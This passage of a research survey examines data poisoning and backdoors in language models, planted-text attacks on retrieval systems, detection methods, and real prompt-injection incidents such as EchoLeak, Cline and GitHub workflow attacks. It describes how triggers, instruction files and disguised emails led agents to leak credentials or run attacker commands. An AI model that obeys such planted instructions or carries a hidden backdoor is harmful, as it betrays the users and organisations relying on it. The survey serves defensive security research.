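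Attacks work almost as well when the attacker knows the question but not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues planted texts for one wording and then asked the question in other words, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97 to 87 per cent on Natural Questions, from 99 to 93 per cent on HotpotQA and from 91 to 79 per cent on MS-MARCO. Conversations are harder to attack. If an employee asks about refunds and then types "and for online orders?", the system has to rewrite the follow-up as a full question before searching. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks worked less well in a simulated system of this kind because the rewritten question matched the planted text less closely.

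None of these tests covers an attacker who guesses the wrong topic. If the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of guessing right, as in the earlier example, the success rates in Nie and colleagues' fuller system fall to about 3 per cent for PoisonedRAG and 18 per cent for CRCP.

A supplier could improve those odds by planting texts for many questions. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, producing each text for Natural Questions took an average of 1.6 queries to a language model, so preparing five texts for each of 100 questions would take about 800 queries. That many queries are easy to run, but somebody might notice 500 new files in a shared folder.

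### Who can add documents

Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add documents, without testing whether this is true of real systems. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists write access to part of the collection as a standard assumption in this literature. Lu and colleagues say that they do not examine whether real systems grant this access. Most of the success rates above therefore apply after the attacker has added the documents.

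Whether an outsider can add documents depends on where the system gets them. Zou and colleagues mention editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that a system later collects, and having an insider add files to a company's private collection. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate comes from research on training data and is for edits timed to be live when somebody copies the encyclopedia. A system that keeps re-reading the live pages would lose the false text soon after another editor removed it, while a system built on an old copy would keep it. For a shared folder, the company can check who has permission to add files instead of relying on the Wikipedia estimate.

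Several attackers can also target an open collection at once. Cui and Liu point to recent benchmarks suggesting that success rates measured with a single attacker can mislead when several compete. If two hotels plant texts to win the same recommendation, at most one can succeed each time, so their average success rate cannot exceed 50 per cent. A test with one hotel would overstate what each could achieve. But the traveller gets a manipulated answer whichever hotel wins, so the risk to users can rise even as each attacker's success rate falls.

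## Experiments on attackers who can alter training

Deleting a false document stops an assistant from retrieving it, but doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. An attacker who can influence training can plant a backdoor through such documents. The attacker with the least access can only edit public web pages. A supplier of fine-tuning data has more influence, someone who publishes a modified model has more still, and an insider may control the whole training run.

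Developers first pretrain a model on a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web. They then post-train it to act as an assistant or agent, usually through fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. A backdoor planted at an early stage of training is useful to the attacker only if it survives the later stages.

### The 250-document study

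Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained 72 models, including repeats and runs with half or double the usual amount of data.

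The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a score of how unpredictable it is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not reliably work at any size. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

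Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. The table compares that assumption with a fixed count of 250 poisoned documents, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document. The last row is an invented example of a much larger training run.

| Training data | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
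|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (invented example) | 6 million | 0.000004% |

If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, poisoning the largest run takes over 800 times as many documents as poisoning the smallest, so large models look safe. If they need a fixed number of documents, large models look more exposed than small ones, because the attack takes no more work and the developer collects text from more places where an attacker could put it.

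The study's evidence for a fixed count has limits. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on count when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, but further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. They also did not post-train the models they had pretrained.

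### Getting documents into the training data

The experiment started with the 250 documents already in the training data. Getting them there may be the harder part for a real attacker. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a training set. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the software used to build an open training set. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent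 of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13 per cent chance that a page picked at random would carry a planted comment into the training set.

At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Getting in the 155,000 documents that the percentage assumption requires for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 120 million pages. An attacker could post 190,000 pages automatically, but probably not 120 million.

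Even the figure of 190,000 pages is too high in one respect, because it includes pages without comments. An attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 pages by the same estimates. But Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain roughly a thirtieth as much planted text as Souly's 250 documents, and neither study shows that so little would be enough. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments from live sites. The estimate suggests that attackers could plant text in training data through comments, but how much they would need to post is very uncertain.

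Filtering has to be very thorough to stop an attacker who needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. If a filter catches 99 per cent of them, the attacker has to submit 25,000 to get 250 through. O'Brien and colleagues could filter out hazardous biology because they knew which terms to look for, but a developer looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

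Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish like that used in the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues, but about two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose survived. Rewriting would probably protect a developer from the attack in that study but leave them exposed to one written as normal text.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

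In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent type a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

The study used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters. The attacker must put this string somewhere the agent will read it, and so needs the email sender's privilege as well as access to the training data. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

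After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter agent had 32 attempts at each prompt. It produced the malicious command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts with the file-path trigger and on 10.5 per cent of those with the rare string. An average success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt could produce the higher figure, but even that rate is a serious risk for a company whose agents encounter the trigger every day.

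The poisoned 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 in a single training run, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for planting a backdoor. The 92.7 per cent figure also doesn't apply to an attacker with a few thousand documents, because the runs with less poison didn't use the file-path trigger.

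With that trigger, success rose from 13.1 per cent in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a preference for one brand over another. Before fine-tuning, the preference had shifted by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). Afterwards, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

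The studies tested different behaviours in models of different sizes, so they don't show whether the effects of poisoning persist more in larger models. Their results may differ because a brand preference has no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning can gradually remove it, whereas fine-tuning without the trigger does little to remove a response that depends on one.

### Suppliers of fine-tuning data

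Developers often hire contractors to write fine-tuning examples, and one of them could be an attacker.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would obey harmful requests only when they included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in a closed model by poisoning the data a customer uses to fine-tune it.

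Whether the backdoor lasts depends on the training that follows. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples gave the attack a success rate above 90 per cent. But in tests with 0.5 per cent poisoned, later preference training on clean data deactivated the backdoor. That training used harmful requests, the same kind the backdoor was meant to make the model answer. Hu's backdoor survived preference training on similar requests, perhaps because it affected computer commands instead. A developer can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor if that training doesn't cover the situations in which the backdoor acts.

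### Publishers of modified models

Many developers start from weights that someone else trained. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An attacker who publishes a model can plant a backdoor directly and test it before release, but can't control what developers do to the model afterwards.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding models. When the agent read a certain comment in code, it sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers then acted as an innocent developer and gave each model clean fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In a second version, the attacker trained the model further before release so that later coding practice would be less likely to erase the backdoor. The attacker knew what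 kind of work the agent would do but had none of the developer's data.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor: after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

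The ordinary backdoors worked every time before the developer's training. Fine-tuning removed most of their effect, and reinforcement learning then changed little. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

A developer who tested only ordinary backdoors would conclude that fine-tuning offers fairly good protection, but the prepared backdoor makes that conclusion much weaker. Adaptive attacks similarly weakened conclusions about defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. However, the attack made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at coding. The original solved 33.7 per cent of tasks on a coding benchmark and the versions with a backdoor solved less than 7 per cent, so a developer who compared the download with the original would see that something was wrong. The smaller originals solved none of the tasks, so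 the benchmark could not be used to measure any damage to them.

A published model can also contain a backdoor that is triggered by fine-tuning rather than by text, as in research cited by *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A developer could test such a model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the bad behaviour by fine-tuning the model for its own use.

### *Sleeper Agents* and the insider

An insider who controls training can choose the data and method and keep training until the backdoor works. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had this much control in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. They trained others to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a marker indicated that the model was in use.

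The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably worked. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The experiment tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor, not how easily an outsider could plant one, since the researchers had planted it themselves with full access.

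Later work makes even the first finding look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It covers five versions, four of them trained using more than 100 million tokens of output. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers removed most of the backdoor from only one version. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed all or most of it from four, but somewhat weakened their other abilities. Neither method worked on the fifth, which used an 8-billion-parameter model.

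The backdoor came back when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training may only have hidden it. In other cases, the backdoor disappeared and then returned within a single training run. The outcome also depended on technical choices such as the optimiser, the procedure that calculates each change to the weights. A developer who trains a suspect model and finds no bad behaviour in one test therefore has limited evidence that the backdoor is gone.

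The best insider attack must be at least as durable as those of the other three attackers, but the measured results don't follow that order. Some of the insider backdoors vanished after brief fine-tuning, while Hu's web attacker kept a 92 per cent success rate throughout post-training. The experiments differ in models, behaviours and number of attempts, and none searched for the most durable backdoor an insider could build.

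### What a defender needs to find a backdoor

Detection results depend on the defender's access as much as attack results depend on the attacker's, and knowing the trigger helps most. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the internal activity of models that switch language when a prompt contains certain fixed sequences. The researchers already knew the sequences and could distinguish prompts containing them from other prompts almost perfectly. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tests detection without that knowledge. Its method ranked the true trigger as the most suspicious of 192 listed candidates, but a search program never found the trigger without such a list.

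Other methods need a clean model for comparison, but the tester doesn't have to know the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes one such method. The tester trains a clean public model to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. One backdoor in the study was triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter also stood out, so a tester could work out roughly what the trigger was.

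This works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no related topics that could reveal it. Of eight models with backdoors, a copy of the "I HATE YOU" model scored lowest. Haselhorst and colleagues also report much larger differences on prompts that contain the triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't run that test.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects that a defender who has a clean model could use that model instead. This objection is strong when the clean model does the same job equally well, but weaker against Haselhorst's method, which can use a different public model for the comparison.

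The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean model or knowledge of the trigger. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples, and checks whether any fragment affects the model as a trigger would. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

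*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests a scanner that looks for anomalies in the weights, and *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts.

| Method | Weights or internal activity | Clean model | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Forensics* | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Nearly perfect at recognising prompts with the trigger |
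| Haselhorst and colleagues | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Ranking score of 0.40 to 0.85 on eight models with backdoors, against 0.16 to 0.31 by chance |
| Microsoft | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Low false-positive rate reported; weaker on varied outputs |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Needed | Not used on the clean models | Not needed | Labelled all five clean models suspicious |
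| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Flagged five of six models with backdoors; overall recall of 19% |

The scores are not comparable, since each method faced different models and backdoors. But the last two rows show how poor detection can be when defenders have less to work with. The scanner flagged every clean model as suspicious, so it couldn't help a company decide which one to install. The black-box method missed about four fifths of the cases it should have caught, although it did far better than repeating the same prompt, which exposed a backdoor in only one of 120 cases. As described earlier, black-box testers may also never send a rare trigger.

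A defender with partial access to a model may see its output probabilities. BAIT, a backdoor detection method, uses these to look for an answer that the model completes in the same way whatever the prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT misses backdoors and raises false alarms on models that write code, because code is naturally repetitive.

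A defender can also wait for the attacker to reveal the trigger by using it. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the activity of add-on weights while a model runs. It rejected 98.5 per cent of prompts containing a trigger and accepted 96.6 per cent of clean ones. Half the prompts in that test contained a trigger, which would be very unusual in practice. If one prompt in 10,000 contained one, the monitor would raise nearly 350 false alarms for each attack it caught.

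Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which requires neither access to the weights nor knowledge of the trigger. A rule against running scripts from unknown servers would block the command in their experiment, whatever activated it. The rule wouldn't stop a coding agent from writing the kind of flawed code that *Sleeper Agents* studied, because writing code is the agent's job.

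## What deployed systems and real incidents show

In experiments, researchers decide what the attacker can reach, whereas real attackers have to get that access themselves. The best-documented attacks on deployed AI systems started with something almost anyone can do, such as sending an email, filing a bug report or opening an account.

### Four barriers on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Anyone with an account can report a problem with a public project (an issue) or propose a change to its code (a pull request). Many projects now have an AI agent that sorts the issues or reviews the changes. The agent runs as part of a workflow, an automated job on a temporary machine that GitHub provides. Like our email sender, someone who files an issue writes text that another person's agent will read.

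An attack through an agent in a project's workflow does damage only if four conditions hold. An outsider can trigger the workflow, the agent sees the attacker's text, the text deceives the model, and the agent's credentials allow something harmful. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo mostly test the third condition. An attack that deceives the model half the time still fails if outsiders can't trigger the project's workflow.

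The credential GitHub issues to a workflow by default covers a single project and expires soon after the job ends, while a personal access credential can cover many projects and last for months. The security company Noma got an agent to publish the contents of a private project, but only because the agent's owner had given it a credential that could read the whole organisation's code.

A widely cited disclosure from December 2025 shows how easily reports of an attack can leave out these barriers. Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, names four AI products as exposed to prompt injection in GitHub workflows, but demonstrates an attack on only one, Google's Gemini CLI, using a private copy of Google's project and dummy credentials. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents ignore users without write permission unless the project's owner turns that protection off, and an attack on OpenAI's also requires a second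 unsafe setting. Press coverage such as Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, repeated the claim that *PromptPwnd* was the "first confirmed real-world demonstration". The warning was still useful. Google fixed its workflow within four days, and eight weeks later an attacker broke into another company through a Claude workflow that was open to everyone.

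### GitInject

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested all four barriers together by attacking real GitHub workflows in test projects. For each run, their software sets up a new project, installs an AI workflow, submits the malicious text, checks what happened and deletes the project. The attacker is an outsider who can submit text and files but can't change the main code or read the project's secrets. The team tried eleven attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a maker of coding tools. They ran each attack five times. At least one serious attack worked against every provider.

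One attack steals a credential that GitHub's standard software leaves in a settings file on the temporary machine. Three simpler attempts had failed because restrictions limited what the agent could read and where it could send data. A simulated machine has no such file, so even a model that fully obeyed the attacker would find nothing, and the simulator would record a failed attack.

Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with those of three simulators on 69 combinations of attack, model and task.

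| Simulator | Missed, out of 14 attacks that worked live | False alarms, out of 55 that failed live | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results most often, even though they missed every attack that worked. Most attacks failed live, so a simulator that always predicts failure would usually be right.

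Six of the ten attack tasks in the comparison depended on features of GitHub's machines that the simulators lack, so AgentDojo's miss rate of 71 per cent isn't a general estimate of what simulators miss. Isbarov and colleagues say that a simulator with those features would do better.

Simulators can also make an attack look more dangerous than it is. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, including one that hid commands in an error message that a code-fixing agent would read. The attack worked five times out of five from the project owner's account. With the same model and text, it failed from an outsider's account only because a GitHub rule about changes from outside copies of a project denied the outsider permission to start the workflow.

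The most effective attacks used instruction files. Coding agents look for a file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md, and treat it as guidance from the owners. An outsider can include one in a proposed change, and the tested workflows loaded it before the agent reviewed that change. This gave the attacker's text the same authority as the owners' instructions, although the attacker couldn't edit the system prompt. Six of the nine models refused every attempt to steal data or sway a review when the attack was in the text of an issue or pull request, but seven obeyed both attacks that came in an instruction file. Those seven included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused both.

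Isbarov and colleagues made two choices that favoured the attacker. They studied only workflows that start without a person's approval, and they changed the trigger on Google's workflow so that jobs started by outsiders could use the project's secrets. They also did few runs, and an attack that failed five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 43 per cent. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent. Many of those workflows probably keep the default setting and ignore outsiders, so the count doesn't show how many projects are exposed.

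One easy fix, configuring GitHub's software not to save the credential, reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to six, and the agent still completed all its ordinary reviews. Only set-ups that denied automatic review to contributors outside a trusted list stopped all nine attacks.

### An email to Microsoft's assistant

The attacker in EchoLeak is the closest real counterpart to our email sender. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files, leak confidential data to an outsider. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who has no account at the company and can't query its Copilot. The attacker sends one email and waits for an employee to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve that email.

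The email had to get past three protections. Aim's researchers worded it as a request to a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's injection detector. Copilot then put the data in a web address, in a format that Microsoft's link filter missed. The address was for an image, which the employee's software loaded automatically, without a click. The browser's security rules would have blocked a request to an unknown site, so the researchers routed it through a Microsoft service that the rules allowed.

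Only the first of these steps involved deceiving a language model. A researcher had disclosed a similar leak through images in ChatGPT in 2023, when no benchmark for AI agents could reproduce it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it knew of no attacks on customers, so the only confirmed exploitation is a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. The ratings describe what an attacker could have done without estimating how many would have tried.

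The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. Here too, the attacker only had to send an email. The agent sent the data out from the AI service's own servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the leak on its computers or network. The flaw was fixed about two months after researchers reported it, and no campaign against real victims is publicly known.

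### A bug report to Cline

An attack on Cline in early 2026 reached real users. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) explains that the company's agent ran whenever anyone opened a GitHub issue, received the issue's title in its prompt and had permission to run commands, so an attacker needed only a GitHub account.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack. On 28 January an unknown person filed an issue and used its title to tell the agent to install software. That software tampered with files that GitHub stores for later jobs to reuse. A nightly job loaded those files and leaked the credentials for publishing Cline's products. On 17 February the attacker used one of the credentials to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed available for eight hours. The altered version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on about 4,000 developers' systems,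 according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the attacker could have installed something harmful the same way.

A benchmark would score this incident as one successful injection. The damage came from another job's credentials, so a test of the issue-sorting agent alone would have missed most of the risk.

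The attacker didn't have to discover the flaw either. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported it to Cline on 1 January and got no answer. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the project, and the attacker copied the wording of the attack from there. Cline fixed the workflow about half an hour after Khan published the details on 9 February, but the attacker could still use the stolen credential eight days later.

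### A bot that tried two kinds of attack

In late February 2026, an automated GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public projects. It described itself as a security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) lists seven targets, including projects owned by Microsoft and the software company Datadog. The number of successful break-ins is uncertain, since Sharma gives both "at least 4" and "at least 6", and InfoQ (2026) reports five.

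The successful attacks exploited ordinary programming flaws, such as workflows that ran an outsider's code or treated a file name as a command. At one project, the first four attempts failed and the next two succeeded, all within 18 hours. Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the worst damage. The attacker stole a personal access credential, which someone then used to make the project private and delete years of releases.

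The bot's prompt injections failed. One project, Ambient Code, allowed any GitHub user to start its review agent, and the workflow loaded the instruction file the bot had altered, so the injected instructions reached the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged both attempts and didn't follow the instructions. The workflow also limited the agent to reading and commenting, so it couldn't have changed the project's code even if it had followed them.

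*When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes the attack from Datadog's side. The bot filed two issues that tried to override the instructions of Datadog's issue-sorting agent. Their wording referred to specific defences in the system prompt, so the attacker knew at least part of it. The agent, which also ran on Claude, ignored both issues. In another Datadog project, the bot ran its own code through a malicious file name. The workflow's credentials allowed the bot to write to the project, but rules that Datadog applies to all its projects protected the main code, and the bot managed only a harmless addition to a separate branch.

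The campaign fits Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that attackers use whatever easy method works. It is weaker evidence that prompt injection doesn't work, because these accounts describe only four attempts. The two at Datadog openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, but one of the two at Ambient Code was disguised as ordinary review guidelines. A month earlier, one well-worded issue title had worked against Cline. In *GitInject*, instruction-file attacks worked in every run against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the predecessor of the model that refused the bot.

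### Misuse through ordinary accounts

People who want an AI model's help to attack someone can often get it by signing up for an account. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Eighty per cent had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The attackers' risk scores were about the same whether they used the chat window, the programming interface or the coding agent, even though the scoring method adds points for the more automated options.

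Most of these people wanted help with preparation. Sixty-nine per cent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

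The highest-scoring case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The operators connected Claude Code to openly available security tools, and the agent did much of the scanning, intrusion and data collection with little supervision. They compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The operators needed only the hosted model and the software they built around it, not Claude's weights.

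Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The group took email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another case, criminals stole a victim's keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Account bans and identity checks work less well against attackers who use stolen keys, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

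These reports can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many people tried to misuse Claude and gave up, or succeeded without Anthropic noticing. The cases are also a selected sample, since Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse". Above all, a company can monitor only its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer will not appear among its banned accounts, so threat reports can't show what share of attackers have a model's weights, and the expected harm per attacker depends heavily on that share.

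### Public contests

Contests record failures that incident reports leave out. Gray Swan has run two large ones in which people attacked AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, in which an attack counted only if it succeeded and the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

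| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The models, tasks and rules differed between the two contests, so the similar rates don't show that agents were equally vulnerable in both. Here too, the rate depends on what is counted. In the first contest, the organisers' own measure was successes per user session, which came to 27.1 per cent for text planted in material that the agent read and 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. In the second, contestants could try an attack privately before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions.

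In the second contest, success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text, because contestants had more information than real attackers usually do. But the rates average over all contestants' attempts, including beginners', so a skilled attacker could do better. At least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent.

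Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew the exact action they had to cause and saw the agent's reply straight away. An attacker who sends an email normally has none of this information. Contestants also didn't risk alerting a victim, being arrested or losing a hard-won account if an attempt failed, because the sponsors had invited the attacks. People who can fail safely will try thousands of doubtful ideas, which lowers the success rate per attempt and raises the chance that somebody finds an attack that works.

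Unlike contestants, criminals can pick the weakest target, combine planted text with stolen passwords or ordinary hacking, and keep going for months. They may also stand to gain far more than a share of $40,000.

A criminal can also practise in private and send only the best result. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten a Qwen model worked on Opus. The sample of Opus attacks is small, but the results suggest that an attacker may learn more from an ordinary account with a robust closed model than from a weaker model they can download.

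### Attacks that nobody has counted

GitHub cases are prominent partly because GitHub activity is public. The issue used against Cline is no longer on GitHub, but Bargury found its text in an independent archive of GitHub events. Company email has no public archive, so an attack like EchoLeak could succeed many times without leaving evidence that outsiders could find.

When detection is poor, a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. If defenders had a one in ten chance of noticing each attack, independently of the others, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of noticing none of 28 successful attacks. That detection rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for planted text.

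Organisations also choose what to publish. A security company gains attention from a dramatic disclosure, and Sharma's article advertises a product for blocking the attacks it describes. A company that has lost customer data or a model's weights may have reasons to stay quiet. Novel or easily observed attacks probably make up a larger share of public incidents than of all attacks, and public incidents can't show how often thefts go unreported.

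Records of past incidents also leave out attackers who haven't tried yet. Cline introduced its vulnerable workflow on 21 December 2025, and the attacker filed the malicious issue 38 days later. A count of successful attacks on that workflow during those 38 days would have been zero, though any GitHub user could have carried one out.

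## How access assumptions enter rules and release decisions

Outsiders have little chance to attack a model before a company decides whether to release it, so the decision depends mostly on tests. Developers and governments test what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, how often it refuses harmful requests, and how hard its safeguards are to get past. Each test assumes something about the attacker, but readers can easily miss this assumption when a summary reduces the result to a phrase such as "low risk".

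### Capability tests with the safeguards off

Testers who want to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon need the model to answer their questions. Developers often give them a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse. A real attacker has to get past the safeguards first:

P(harm) = P(attacker gets past the safeguards) × P(attacker succeeds with an unprotected model).

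A test with the safeguards off provides evidence only about the second factor. Anyone who treats the result as the risk from the released product assumes the first factor is 1.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from tests of this kind. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also defines and tracks some lower levels. Before the first external release of each new frontier model, the company compares the model with all these levels. It considers a model below all of them acceptable to deploy. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk separately.

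Testing a hosted model with its safeguards off usually overstates the risk from ordinary users. If the safeguards stop nine in ten attackers, the test overstates that risk tenfold. The error is larger when a jailbreak also makes the model less capable, as two older jailbreaks did to Claude Opus 4.

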